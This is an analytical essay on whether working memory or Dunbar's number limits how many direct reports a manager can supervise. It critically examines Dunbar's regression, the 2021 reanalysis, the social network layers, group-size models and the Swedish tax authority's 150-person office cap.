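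The manager reads the notes from the last meeting with Maria and then meets her again. Maria says that a supplier will deliver a part two weeks late. The manager is now thinking about three things: the late part, the date Maria promised her customer, and whether the customer would accept half the order. Maria adds that Tom's team was going to test the part, which makes four. The other ten people the manager supervises aren't in the manager's working memory.

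The manager writes "ask Tom about test dates" and stops thinking about Tom. When Tom comes in on Wednesday, the manager reads the note and remembers what to ask. Seeing Tom would probably help even without the note. Cowan thinks a setting makes things connected with it easier to recall, so the names of fruits come to mind more easily in a grocery store than in a clothing store.

If the manager had 24 direct reports, the meeting with Maria would be the same, and the manager would still have three or four things in mind. But the meetings would take twelve hours a week instead of six, so the added burden would be on the manager's time, as Hamilton thought.

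Some decisions do involve everyone. Suppose the manager has one spare engineer and all twelve reports want her. The manager can compare the first two requests, keep the stronger one, compare it with the third, and continue through the list. Each comparison involves only three things, the two requests and the criterion for judging them. It takes 11 comparisons to get through 12 requests and 23 to get through 24. Adding people therefore makes the decision take longer, but it doesn't increase how much the manager has to hold in mind at once.

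The manager might still forget to write the note, or forget on Friday why Monday's request was urgent. These are failures of long-term memory or record-keeping, so the working-memory limit of four items is irrelevant to them.

### When memory could set the limit

The Friday decision worked because the manager could judge each request without knowing what would happen to the others. But if giving the engineer to Tom would delay Maria, and Maria's delay would free two people who could do Tom's work, the manager has to consider the combinations. That is tedious on a Friday afternoon with a sheet of paper, and could be impossible with less time and no paper.

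A fire officer might have five crews inside a building, hear from them only by radio, and have no board to mark their positions on. If one crew opens a door, the fire may spread towards another, and if one uses more water, the pressure may drop for the rest. The officer can't deal with the crews in turn, because the right instruction for one depends on where the others are now. His long-term memory doesn't help much, since it can't include which floor a crew has just reached, and notes go out of date while he is writing them.

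Here every part of the argument is reasonably sound, and the limit may even be below four. Cowan excluded tasks in which people have to keep updating what they remember, such as comparing each item in a series with the one three places earlier. He thinks the updating takes up capacity, which would explain why people find these tasks hard even with three items. Expertise would help an officer in a fire that develops in a familiar way, but perhaps not much in an unfamiliar one, just as the chess masters lost most of their advantage on random boards.

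A limit of this kind would also justify the exception Graicunas and Urwick made for subordinates whose work doesn't interlock, because the supervisor never has to keep those people in mind at the same time.

Even so, the limit applies to the number of situations that affect one another, which may be much smaller than the number of subordinates. An officer with twelve crews, three of them in the same stairwell, has to compare only those three. The limit also lasts only as long as the emergency, and a display can relax it. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a series of studies on people who operate several unmanned aircraft, began with a task that relied heavily on memory. Operators had to check each aircraft's condition repeatedly during a mission by comparing the figures on a form with the manufacturer's checklist. The researchers redesigned the form so that orange and red indicators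 marked the faults, and operators no longer had to remember the normal values.

A span limit based on working memory is sensible when nobody can provide a display and the subordinates' situations are changing quickly and affecting one another. Four is a fair guess at what that limit should be. Few managers work under those conditions for more than an occasional hour.

### Testing memory against span

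An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would have to measure each supervisor's working-memory capacity beforehand, for instance with the coloured squares, then vary the number of subordinates and record delays and missed mistakes. They would also vary whether supervisors have a board showing everyone's current state and whether the subordinates' work is interlocking or independent.

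If working memory limits how many people one can supervise, a supervisor who can hold three chunks should start to fail with fewer subordinates than one who can hold five. The failures should be worse when subordinates' tasks depend on one another, and should mostly disappear when a board displays the status of the work. If time is the limit, the supervisor's working-memory capacity should matter little, and performance should depend on how many minutes each subordinate needs.

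There doesn't seem to be a study of whether working-memory capacity limits how many people a manager can supervise. The closest studies come from military research on controlling several aircraft at once. Amaddio (2015), in *The Cognition of Multiaircraft Control (MAC)*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, cited Miller's seven and predicted that people could attend to about that many aircraft. The 21 participants listened for the call signs, or radio names, of either five or seven aircraft. Calls came every five seconds, about half of them for other aircraft. When participants heard one of their own call signs, they looked up a number on a grid and typed it. Otherwise they typed zero. In some trials, the calls for other aircraft included call signs that had been the participant's own in the previous trial, to test whether people would confuse old and new.

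| Call signs to listen for | Old call signs mixed in | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 93.7% | 3.43 seconds |
| 5 | Yes | 97.1% | 3.34 seconds |
| 7 | No | 94.1% | 3.59 seconds |
| 7 | Yes | 91.7% | 3.58 seconds |

Participants were a little slower with seven call signs than with five, but did not rate seven as harder work. They were less accurate with seven only when old call signs were mixed in, and even then they got more than nine in ten right. These results show no sign of a four-item memory limit, probably because participants could take as long as they liked to learn the list beforehand and only had to recognise the names. Also, because there were thirteen call signs in all, some participants handled the trials with seven by listening for the six that weren't theirs.

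Amaddio asked participants how many call signs they could monitor comfortably, and their answers ranged from three to eight, with an average of 5.9. But the participants were not flying anything and had no navigation or other duties. The experiment tested their ability to keep track of names, which is a small part of supervising aircraft and a smaller part of supervising people.

McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles*, used a fuller task and did find a link with working memory. Teams of two ran a simulated air defence under lighter and heavier loads, with an automated aid whose reliability varied. Teams with better spatial working memory (memory for where things are) performed better, and spatial memory predicted performance more strongly than other kinds of working memory did. Performance fell under the heavier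 load, but it fell less when the aid was reliable.

This supports the idea that memory matters when people must attend to several moving things at once, but it doesn't show that each aircraft takes up a chunk of working memory, or that teams fail when the number of aircraft exceeds their capacity. Delaney notes that people with greater working-memory capacity do better on many tasks, including reading, which involves no supervision. The effect of the automated aid is easier to interpret, because the same load hurt performance less when the teams had reliable help with it.

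## How Dunbar's number was derived and how firm it is

Dunbar's number began as a prediction about humans from data on other primates. It rests on the social brain hypothesis, the idea that primates evolved large brains because they live in complicated societies. A monkey has to keep track of who is allied with whom and who is likely to start a fight. This quickly gets harder as the group grows, because the number of pairs rises from 10 in a group of five to 1,225 in a group of fifty.

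In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, Dunbar tested this idea against the theory that primates need large brains for ecological reasons, such as finding food. The relative size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, correlated with group size but not with the ecological measures. He suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and so how many relationships it can monitor.

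Dunbar's number is a separate limit from working memory. In *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, Dunbar (2020) says that people often mistake group cohesion for a memory problem. He thinks the hard part is predicting how others will behave and judging how far to trust them.

### The regression, step by step

Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, extended the result to people. He had data on 36 genera, or groups of closely related species. For each one he took the mean group size, N, and the neocortex ratio, CR, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two:

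log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log CR

The line accounts for about 76% of the variation in group size among the genera. To estimate human group size, Dunbar used a brain of 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, of which 1,006.5 are neocortex. The ratio of neocortex to the rest of the brain is therefore 1,006.5 ÷ 245.3, or about 4.1. The base-10 logarithm of 4.1 is 0.6128. Multiplying that by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.1697, and 10 to that power is 147.8.

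The arithmetic is right, but the prediction is sensitive to the brain measurements because predicted group size rises with more than the third power of the ratio. Raising the ratio by a tenth adds nearly 40% to the predicted group size, and doubling it makes the group about ten times as large.

Dunbar gave a 95% confidence interval of 100.2 to 231.1 for his predicted human group size. He acknowledged that statisticians disapprove of extending a line beyond the data, but defended doing so because his purpose was "exploratory rather than explanatory". He put the human neocortex ratio about 50% above that of any other primate. However, the group size he predicts for chimpanzees, 62.5, implies a ratio of about 3.2, so the gap may be nearer 30%. No living species fall in the gap to show whether the line stays straight.

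Dunbar also tried other measures of brain size, which predicted human groups of 107.6, 189.1 and 248.6. He preferred the neocortex ratio, which gave about 150, because it fitted the other primates best. That is a sensible way to choose, but 150 is still one of several estimates from the same method.

### Why a regression gives an average

Dunbar's figure of 148 is an estimate of the typical size of a human group, although people usually quote 150 as a maximum. A regression can't give a maximum, because its line runs through the middle of the points, with some above it and some below. Each point in Dunbar's data was also a mean, taken over the groups of one genus, so some human groups should be larger than 148.

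Dunbar used mean rather than maximum group sizes because of how primate groups divide. Unlike a flock of birds, which can lose members one at a time, a primate group has to grow until it can split into two groups that are each big enough to survive. Its size therefore swings around an optimum, and the largest groups are the ones about to split. He concluded that the mean is a better estimate of the size a species can sustain.

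That is a fair argument about monkeys. But Dunbar also wrote of an "upper limit to group size" and of the maximum number of individuals an animal can have relationships with. Under his argument, "limit" has to mean a size that groups fluctuate around. To estimate a true maximum, a researcher would have to fit a line along the upper edge of the data points.

Dunbar's human evidence also mixes maximum group sizes with averages. The Hutterites, a religious group who farm communally in North America, split a community when it reaches about 150 people, and the 51 communities in one census averaged 107. In the tribal societies that Dunbar surveyed, villages and clans averaged 148, and the largest had over 220 people. He counts both the Hutterite limit and the tribal average as support for his number.

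### Villages and Christmas cards

Dunbar looked for human groups of the predicted size among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, because he took their way of life to be closest to that of the people in whom the modern brain evolved. He found groups of three sizes: overnight camps of 30 to 50 people, villages or clans of 100 to 200, and tribes of 500 to 2,500. Nine societies had accurate counts for the middle size, with a mean of 148.4 people and a range of 90 to 221.5.

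Dunbar asked only whether some kind of group consistently has about 150 people. People everywhere belong to groups within groups, so one near that size is fairly likely to turn up. The test was still somewhat informative, because the average camp and the average tribe both fell well outside the range he predicted. But some of the middle-sized groups gathered only about once a year, for rituals, and ethnographers had often described them without recording their size.

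*Social Network Size in Humans* (Hill and Dunbar, 2003) used Christmas cards to estimate the size of social networks in modern Britain. Hill and Dunbar reasoned that Christmas is when people in Western countries try to contact everyone whose relationship they value. Forty-three households, all white British, filled in a questionnaire while writing their cards. They sent an average of 68 cards each, and because many cards went to couples and families, the mean network was 153.5 people. The mean fell to 124.9 when counting only the people the senders meant to contact, rather than everyone at the address, but only 22 questionnaires recorded the difference.

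Both figures are well inside the predicted interval of 100 to 231, but that interval is wide enough to include almost any plausible count of cards. The standard deviation was 84.5, so households with networks of 69 and 238 people were each only one standard deviation from the mean.

By 2020 Dunbar had collected eleven estimates of the size of personal networks, which averaged 153.6. His estimates of community size averaged 158, including about 150 for English villages in the Domesday Book of 1087 and 160 for those in the eighteenth century. Both averages are close to the prediction, but the individual estimates of network size range from under 80 people to 250. The network average also gives every study equal weight, whether it covered 43 households or a million Facebook users, and it mixes different quantities. One of the eleven estimates is the length of American wedding guest lists, which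 probably depends on the price of catering as well as on neocortex size.

Estimates of network size also depend on what counts as a relationship. Hill and Dunbar note that there was little consensus on what a social network is, and that earlier studies put total networks at about 250 to about 5,000 people, depending on the definition. Dunbar's 150 covers the people one makes some effort to stay in touch with, excluding those one merely recognises.

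### The layers of 5, 15, 50 and 150

Dunbar divides the 150 into layers, like nested circles around a person. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (2026) sets out the usual definitions by frequency of contact:

| People, counted cumulatively | Name of the layer | Contact at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Support clique | Every week |
| 15 | Sympathy group | Every month |
| 50 | Affinity group | Every six months |
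| 150 | Active network | Every year |

Each layer includes the one before it and is about three times the size, so the 15 are the five closest people and ten more. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* (Dunbar, 2025) describes the contact frequencies as the minimum needed to keep a relationship stable. A friendship weakens measurably within months if contact falls short, although a close friend probably drops out of the 150 only after about three years without contact. Family and friends each fill about half of the places.

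In that paper Dunbar says that the time and effort of keeping up friendships ultimately limit the network to about 150 people. The minimum contact frequencies allow a partial check. Five people seen weekly take 260 contacts a year, the next ten take 120, the next 35 take 70, and the last hundred take 100. The total is 550 contacts a year, or about three every two days, nearly half of them with the five closest people. Another fifty people seen once a year would add only fifty contacts. The contacts may be long and most people exceed the minimum, but on these figures it is hard to see why a network should stop at 150 rather than 200.

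Researchers look for the layers with clustering algorithms, which divide a person's contacts into groups where there are gaps in how often they are in touch. The results roughly fit the predicted pattern. In the Christmas card study, Hill and Dunbar adjusted for distance and for whether the recipient was a colleague or lived overseas, and found breaks at 7, 20 and 35 people, with possible ones at 70 and 100.

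Phone records provide much larger samples. *Calling Dunbar's Numbers* (2016), by Dunbar and two colleagues, found strong evidence of layers in mobile phone calls, with sizes generally somewhat smaller than predicted. They analysed users who called more than 100 people, so the outermost layer was bound to exceed 100. Users who called between 50 and 100 people in the year also matched the three inner layers well, which is better evidence because their networks were a different size.

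A second analysis, of Chinese phone records, gave more mixed results. *Comparative analysis of layered structures in empirical investor networks and cellphone communication* (2019) found four layers close to 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, plus an inner layer of one to three. But when two algorithms sorted the same user's contacts, the average overlap between their results was only 0.23, where 1 means identical. That is low for layers that are supposed to have sharp boundaries. The average sizes may be fairly stable even if nobody can reliably say which layer a particular friend belongs to.

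### The 2021 reanalysis

The most thorough critique of the derivation is *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* (Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind, 2021), which repeated the derivation with newer and larger datasets covering neocortex volumes for 71 species and brain weights for 142. Its models also used the primate family tree to correct for shared ancestry. Closely related species tend to resemble one another because they inherited the same traits, so two kinds of baboon are not two independent pieces of evidence.

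They fitted each model with both a Bayesian method and generalised least squares, then put in the human values as Dunbar had done.

| What predicts group size | Method | Predicted human group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex, with the rest of the brain as a separate variable | Bayesian | 69.2 | 3.8 to 292.0 |
| Neocortex, with the rest of the brain as a separate variable | Least squares | 16.4 | 2.1 to 127.7 |
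| Neocortex ratio | Bayesian | 108.6 | 4.6 to 520.0 |
| Neocortex ratio | Least squares | 42.0 | 5.2 to 336.3 |
| Brain weight and body weight | Bayesian | 79.8 | 4.1 to 329.9 |
| Brain weight and body weight | Least squares | 23.6 | 3.2 to 175.6 |

Models that used brain volume instead of brain weight gave almost the same results as the last two rows. Across all these models, the Bayesian estimates range from 69 to 109 and the least-squares estimates from 16 to 42, with intervals reaching as low as 2 and as high as 520. Lindenfors and colleagues think the model in the first row is the best test of Dunbar's idea, and its results are consistent with people living in groups the size of a household or a school. One model in their supplementary material gave an estimate of 134, which is close to 150, but its interval was 7 to 583.

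They also pointed out that all of these figures, like Dunbar's, are averages. For anyone who wanted an upper bound, they thought the top of the interval would be a better choice, and it is above 150 in almost every model. (Even that would not be a true ceiling, since the interval describes uncertainty about a typical group.) They concluded that specifying any one number is "futile".

The claim here is only that the relationship between brain size and group size in primates is too loose to yield a number for humans, who are at the far end of the graph. The two may still be related. The broader social brain hypothesis is in dispute, though that dispute does not affect the width of the intervals. Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, counts more than fifty published analyses and says that all but five support it. Outside primates the evidence is mixed. *Social fish have larger brains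 and greater relative telencephalon sizes* reports the expected pattern, although it describes the hypothesis as contentious, and *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reports the opposite.

### Dunbar's replies on the statistics

Dunbar made several objections, and they deserve separate treatment because they are not equally good.

His first point was about how to fit the line. Ordinary least squares assumes that the values on the horizontal axis, here brain size, contain no error. When they do, the fitted line is too flat and its predictions are too low at the right-hand end, where humans are. In *Dunbar's number*, Dunbar recommended reduced major axis regression, which allows for error on both axes and is the method he had used originally. He wrote that, on the same data, least squares predicts 71 and reduced major axis regression predicts 158.

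The flattening is real, but Lindenfors and his co-authors replied on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, that the recommended method severely overcorrects for it. When they applied it to their own data, it gave 289.8, and 404.1 for monkeys and apes alone. Even if the method is right, it gives 158 with one set of primates and 404 with another, so using it doesn't establish 150.

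Dunbar's second objection, in a longer reply titled *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, is that primates fall into four "grades", or parallel bands. Within each band, group size rises steeply with the neocortex ratio, and a single line through all the bands is flatter than the line for any one of them. He concludes that a prediction for humans should use the band that contains the apes. For the full dataset, he predicts a human group size of 82 with least squares and 132 with his preferred method. The line for the ape band predicts 152, with an interval of 100 to 227.5, and the observed human mean is 154.

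This is less of a success than it seems, because the line that predicts the human value appears to have been fitted with that value included. Dunbar describes the band as including humans and lists a separate equation for apes alone. Putting a ratio of 4.1 into the apes-only equation gives about 140, which is still close to 150, but that line is fitted to four points (gibbons, gorillas, orang-utans and chimpanzees). Lindenfors and his co-authors add that the grades ignore how the species are related, and that each new version of the analysis produces a new Dunbar's number.

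His third objection was that the intervals of 2 to 520 are the wrong kind. Statisticians use a narrow confidence interval for where the regression line lies and a wide prediction interval for where a single new case may fall. The latter also allows for the scatter of points around the line. (Dunbar's paper swaps these names.) With ordinary least squares on his own data, the narrow interval is 56 to 122 and the wide one is 26 to 246. He says only the narrow one matters, because the aim is to predict the mean for humans, and he takes the wide one to cover all possible samples of human populations.

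He seems to be mistaken here. Each point on his graph represents a genus rather than a population, and the scatter shows how far a genus can fall from the line. Humans might fall as far from it as the other genera do, so the wide interval is the relevant one. The published interval of 100 to 231 is proportionally about as wide as his narrow interval, which suggests that it also leaves out the scatter. Including the scatter would widen the interval for the 1993 prediction to something like 45 to 440.

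Dunbar's last and best argument is that anyone who wants to refute the number should show that human groups have no characteristic size. He cites 24 samples with a mean of about 154, and these counts do not depend on the regression. He also cites organisations that have adopted the number, including the Swedish tax authority, but adoption only shows that people find it convincing. Without the regression, however, 150 is an average of surveys whose results differ by a factor of three, and the surveys do not show that brain size determines the number.

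### Whether culture extends the limit

*Dunbar's Number*, by the anthropologists De Ruiter, Weston and Lyon (2011), objected to inferring human group size from brain size. It argued that how people manage information is not a simple product of brain physiology. Lindenfors and colleagues quote its criticism that Dunbar ignores the "cultural mechanisms, practices, and social structures" that humans use to make up for what their brains may lack.

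Kinship terms were one of their main examples. Societies classify relatives differently, and in many a word such as "uncle" covers a large class of people and carries set duties. Someone who learns that a stranger is an uncle knows at once roughly how to treat him and what to expect. The word partly substitutes for years of acquaintance, much as grouping and notes reduce the load on working memory.

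Dunbar answers that the number applies only to "quality relationships", and that online platforms add acquaintances beyond them. In Live Science's *Are humans limited to 150 friends?*, he says of modern technology, "It hasn't changed anything." The phone and social media data give him some support, since people still concentrate their contact on a few others even when messages are easy to send.

But Dunbar's own theory gives culture a large role. Monkeys and apes maintain their relationships by grooming, one partner at a time. Dunbar calculated in 1993 that people in groups of 148 would have to spend 42% of the day grooming, whereas the highest figure for any primate species was about 19%. He proposed that language evolved as a less time-consuming substitute, because a speaker can address several listeners at once and do other things meanwhile. So he accepts that a new way of communicating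 once made much larger groups possible. He can reply that language saved time without raising the limit set by the brain. De Ruiter and colleagues would ask why writing, kinship systems and formal offices could not relieve the brain too. A regression on other primates cannot settle that, because they have none of these things.

The two sides are also partly talking about different things. If a relationship counts only when it rests on personal knowledge and regular contact, then by definition a cultural device that makes personal knowledge unnecessary can't raise the number of relationships, though it can raise the number of people someone deals with successfully.

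### How much people differ

Dunbar wrote in 2024 that the population average is always about 150, with considerable variation by gender, age, personality and circumstances. In his 2020 review he reported that networks are largest when people are in their twenties and thirties, that extroverts have larger networks than introverts, and that women tend to have larger inner layers than men but smaller outer ones.

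If brain size sets the limit, some of this variation should show up in brain scans. Powell, Lewis and colleagues scanned 40 healthy adults for *Orbital prefrontal cortex volume predicts social network size* and found that people with a larger orbital prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, had larger social networks. Dunbar counts about twenty such studies. They are probably better evidence for a link between brains and social life in humans than the line fitted to data on monkeys, although they can't easily show whether a bigger region allows more friends or more friends enlarge the region. If the limit varies with each person's brain, it is a poor basis for setting one number for everybody.

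In *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 906 people online and asked what percentage of their social energy went to their closest 5, their closest 15 and their outer 150. The answers varied widely. Extraversion did not predict them, contrary to what the researchers expected, and people with higher self-esteem gave relatively more to the middle layer than to the innermost one. The survey does not test whether the layers exist, because the researchers first explained Dunbar's number to the participants and showed them pictures of the layers. They also collected the answers at the end of April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when few people's social lives were normal.

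According to *Social Physics*, an October 2026 review, researchers still debate the exact sizes of the layers and whether they are universal, but it is well established that relationships compete for scarce time and attention. That broader finding would hold whether the average network had 90 people or 250.

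## Whether limits on social relationships limit the number of direct reports

Dunbar's 150 includes everyone with whom a person keeps up a relationship, and few of them are colleagues. In Hill and Dunbar's Christmas card study, friends made up 63% of the average network of 153.5 people, relatives 25%, work colleagues 8% and neighbours 4%. Eight per cent is about twelve people, who would include bosses and peers as well as any subordinates.

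If Dunbar's 150 is a limit, it covers all of a person's relationships, and most of a manager's are with people outside work. Since nobody recommends 150 direct reports, people who use Dunbar's work to justify a limit on direct reports tend to cite his smaller social layers of 5 and 15.

### The layers as span limits

In *15 Direct Reports and The Mythical Man(agement) Month*, MacKay (2026) used the layers to criticise the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which had announced that its managers would have up to 15 direct reports. He wrote that 15 is at the outer edge of the layer in which people naturally maintain close working relationships, and that companies going further ask people to care about more colleagues "than their brains are built to track".

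MacKay dislikes Coinbase's plan, but a limit of 15 would permit it. His own upper target is seven or eight, which falls between two of Dunbar's layers and comes from his experience running discussion groups. He also argues that fifteen weekly half-hour meetings take up a whole working day, an argument that doesn't depend on Dunbar's number.

He accepts that the exact figures are in dispute but thinks people differ only within a range. As evidence, he writes that some people were found to give 45% of their social attention to their inner five and others only 15%. Those percentages are a hypothetical example from the introduction to the survey by Li and colleagues. The survey's participants reported giving an average of 58% of their energy to the closest five people, 25% to the next ten and 17% to the other 135.

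Dunbar himself has helped turn the layers into business advice. In *The Social Brain*, which Wooldridge reviewed in *How to escape the hell of meetings*, Dunbar and two colleagues at Oxford's business school recommend groups of five for fast decisions, 12 to 15 for complex ones, and up to 50 for sharing information. To support the figure of five, they cite an analysis of 58 software teams, in which the five most successful averaged 4.4 members and the five least successful averaged 7.8. This comparison ignores the other 48 teams, and the larger teams may have had harder projects. The advice is also about the size of meetings, and a manager with twelve direct reports can still call a meeting of five.

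The layers could limit a manager's span only if subordinates took up places in them, and hardly any places are free. In *How Your Brain Makes Friends with Robin Dunbar Transcript*, a podcast interview for the office furniture company Steelcase, Dunbar describes the inner five as half family and half friends. A manager with a husband, two parents, a sister and a best friend has already filled that layer, so she couldn't have any direct reports if they had to fit in it.

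Subordinates may belong outside the 150 relationships of Dunbar's number. *Achieve efficiency in groups using Dunbar’s number* (Anderson, 2020) quotes Dunbar as placing the colleagues we see every day in "the outer spheres", among people we happily have a cup of tea with but probably wouldn't invite to a big fiftieth birthday party. He seems to mean the layer of acquaintances, which extends to about 500 people. That layer has room for about 350 people beyond the 150, far too many to justify any limit on direct reports.

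Most subordinates belong in an outer layer of Dunbar's model when sorted by closeness, but in the innermost layer when sorted by frequency of contact. The innermost layer has room for five people and contains those one contacts at least once a week. A manager with twelve direct reports is probably in touch with all of them that often, which puts twelve people in that layer before counting anyone at home. In private life, closeness and frequency usually go together because people choose to see those they are close to, but at work the job largely decides who meets whom.

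Hill and Dunbar found that senders had been in touch more recently with work colleagues than with other people at the same distance and with the same emotional closeness. They called working together a "passive" factor, meaning that it affects contact without anyone intending it, and sensibly removed its effect before looking for layers. Because the layers exclude that effect, they are an odd basis for a rule about people who work together.

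An advocate of the layers could reply that people have a second network at work, with its own five and fifteen. But if the brain sets the limit, it is unclear why the same brain would have room for a second network. A second network is more plausible if time sets the limit, because employers pay for the extra hours. But then the size of the layers at work should depend on how many hours a manager has and how long each person needs, so there is no reason to expect the numbers from Christmas cards and phone records to apply.

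Supervision also doesn't require closeness. Leader–member exchange theory, which concerns how leaders' relationships with individual subordinates differ, assumes a scarcity much like the one Dunbar does. According to *Incidence of Leader–Member Exchange Quality, Communication Satisfaction, and Employee Work Engagement* (2022), the theory is that leaders have limited resources and so distribute them selectively. Some subordinates belong to an "in-group" that gets more trust, support and feedback. *Artificial intelligence and Chinese university teachers’ work performance* (2025) describes leaders as having little contact with the "out-group" beyond what the job formally requires. Out-group subordinates probably have a worse time at work, but they still count towards their supervisor's span.

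### A survey of professional communities

Webber and Dunbar (2020), in *The fractal structure of communities of practice*, looked for the layers in communities of practice, which are groups of people who share a craft or profession and meet to exchange knowledge, such as software testers from different teams in one company.

Webber, a consultant, recruited respondents through her Twitter account and a mailing list of 933 people who had downloaded her material on such communities. This convenience sample of 111 people described 130 communities. Many respondents probably worked in digital and IT jobs, and most were probably in Britain.

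The survey asked roughly how many members each community had, how many people led it, and how often it met. The communities averaged 180 members, with a standard deviation of 494 because a few were very large. No standard statistical curve fitted the sizes, so Webber and Dunbar treated them as a mixture of several overlapping groups. They ran a clustering algorithm with between two and ten clusters and judged six the best fit.

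| Mean size of cluster | Corresponding layer | Average days between meetings | Average days between contacts in personal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 12.6 | 6.4 |
| 11 | 15 | 23.9 | 17.2 |
| 30 | 50 | 25.0 | 72.5 |
| 112 | 150 | 46.3 | 143.7 |
| 389 | 500 | 64.2 | |
| 1,738 | 1,500 | 245.9 | |

Five of the six cluster means are 20% to 40% below the usual round number for their layer. Webber and Dunbar instead compared them with averages from earlier studies, mostly of hunter-gatherers, and found no significant differences. This test is very easy to pass. For the layer of 50, the earlier average was 42.8 with a margin of 18, and any cluster mean between about 7 and 78 would have counted as a match. The cluster with a mean of 11 matched both the layer of 15 and the layer of 50.

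Each cluster is on average 3.4 times the size of the one before, close to the factor of three between Dunbar's layers. But Webber and Dunbar seem to have clustered the logarithms of the sizes (the third mean before rounding, 30.2, is 10 to the power of 1.48). An algorithm that divides a logarithmic scale into six parts tends to produce clusters separated by similar ratios, and getting from 4 to 1,738 in five equal steps means multiplying by 3.4 each time, whatever the sizes in between. People estimating a group's size also like round numbers, and 5, 15, 50 and 150 are all round.

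Larger communities met less often, and size explained about a quarter of the variation in the time between meetings. Webber and Dunbar thought these intervals roughly resembled those between contacts in personal networks, but the resemblance is very rough. The smallest communities met about half as often as people contact their closest friends, while communities of about 30 and 112 members met roughly three times as often as people contact the corresponding layers of their networks.

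In some of the communities surveyed, all the members shared the work of organising, but only up to a size of about 40. Larger communities had designated leaders, usually either one person or a team of five to ten. Hutterite colonies fit this pattern even though they govern themselves democratically with 100 to 150 people. Webber and Dunbar point out that only the adult men take part in the decisions, and there are usually 20 to 40 of them.

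This is reasonable evidence that a group without formal leaders gets hard to run somewhere above 40 members. It isn't evidence of how many people one leader can supervise, because the leaders in the survey coordinated a community, set its agenda and managed its meetings, but their role didn't include assigning or checking members' work. Whether a community had one leader or a team also didn't appear to depend on its size, which would count against a span limit if these leaders were supervisors.

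Webber and Dunbar acknowledge that they see no obvious reason why the sizes of groups should match the sizes of the layers in one person's social network. They suggest that both may be built by joining small core groups through weaker ties. A span limit based on community sizes depends on this match, because a span is the number of links from one person, while a community's size is the number of people in a group. In his 2025 review, Dunbar nevertheless averages the sizes of business organisations and personal networks together.

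### The best size for a group

Brains are not the only possible explanation for layered groups. Lera and Sornette (2019), in *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations*, explain them by a trade-off between what people gain from working together and what it costs them to coordinate. For a group of N people who all deal with one another, they write net output as

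Π = μN^β − λN²

The first term is the group's output, and μ is the group's productivity. The exponent β sets how fast output grows with group size. Doubling the group doubles output if β is 1 and multiplies it by about 2.8 if β is 1.5. The second term is the output lost to coordination. It grows with the square of N because the number of pairs does, and λ sets the loss per pair.

As long as β is below 2, the cost eventually grows faster than the output, so there is a best size. It is the point at which one more person would add as much cost as output, where μβN^(β−1) = 2λN. Solving for N gives

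N* = (μβ/2λ)^(1/(2−β))

With β at 1.5, this simplifies to N* = (0.75 × μ/λ)². Lera and Sornette set N* to Dunbar's number and calculated that μ/λ must be about 16, since (0.75 × 16)² = 144. They therefore assumed Dunbar's number rather than deriving it. The formula would equally give a best group size of 20 if μ/λ were about 6.

The formula is also very sensitive to β. If μ/λ stays at 16, the best size is 56 when β is 1.4 and 586 when β is 1.6. Lera and Sornette took 1.5 from research on open-source software projects, where output grows faster than headcount in groups of up to 30 or 50 people. They acknowledge that in larger groups output may grow only in proportion to headcount, or more slowly, which makes 1.5 a doubtful choice for a group of 150.

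Another assumption is that everyone deals with everyone. A supervisor with twelve direct reports has twelve relationships with them, and they have 66 among themselves. If only the supervisor's relationships take effort, the effort grows in proportion to N, and with β above 1 there is no best size because a bigger group is always better. If all the subordinates' work interlocks, the effort grows more nearly in proportion to N². This difference is a better justification than memory for Graicunas and Urwick's exception for subordinates who work independently.

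Lera and Sornette think that people in large organisations form subgroups and deal with the others through representatives, rather than working as one big group. In a flat group of 1,000 people, coordination takes about 1,000², or a million, units of effort. With 100 groups of ten and one representative from each, it takes 100 × 10² units within the groups plus 100² between the representatives, or 20,000 in total. Adding further levels reduces the effort again.

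In Lera and Sornette's full model, each level of the hierarchy can have its own productivity and coordination cost. When all levels contribute fairly evenly to output, the best structure usually combines two to four groups into each larger one, much like Dunbar's layers. When only the bottom level produces anything and the higher levels coordinate, the best group sizes vary by level, and they use this case to explain spans of 3 to 20. For 4,096 people and one choice of parameter values, the best sizes from the bottom up are about 9, 3, 3, 6 and 9. They compare this with the "hourglass" pattern in many large American companies, where vice-presidents have eight or nine direct reports, directors three to six and first-line supervisors eight to fourteen.

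So even in a theory that accounts for the layers, the layers do not determine the spans. With different values, the best organisation has about 15 people in two teams of seven, and Lera and Sornette stress that the numbers depend on the values chosen. A company using the model would have to estimate the productivity and coordination costs of its own work, which probably differ between a call centre and a design office.

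### The Swedish tax offices

In 2007 the Swedish tax authority used Dunbar's number to set a maximum of 150 employees per office. *Swedish tax collectors organized by apes* (The Local, 2007) reported that the authority was moving work from small towns to larger ones, mainly for economies of scale, in a reorganisation that affected about 1,350 people. The limit appeared in a leaked internal report, which cited studies of primates and a formula by which the "optimum (or largest possible)" group was 147.8 people. Employees told a news agency that they "seriously questioned" the comparison with apes and doubted the basis of the rest of the plan.

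The officials treated an average as a maximum, and kept the decimal place despite the wide interval around it. They also assumed that a person's whole network consisted of colleagues. Lindenfors and colleagues remark that the rule implies, they hope unintentionally, that staff have no family or friends outside work. If colleagues made up only 8% of the network, as in the Christmas card study, the largest office allowed would have about thirteen people.

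As with Jon Miller's structure of 156 people, the size of the whole office did not determine how many people each manager in it supervised. The tax authority, like any other organisation that caps its sites at 150, is a precedent for limiting unit size.

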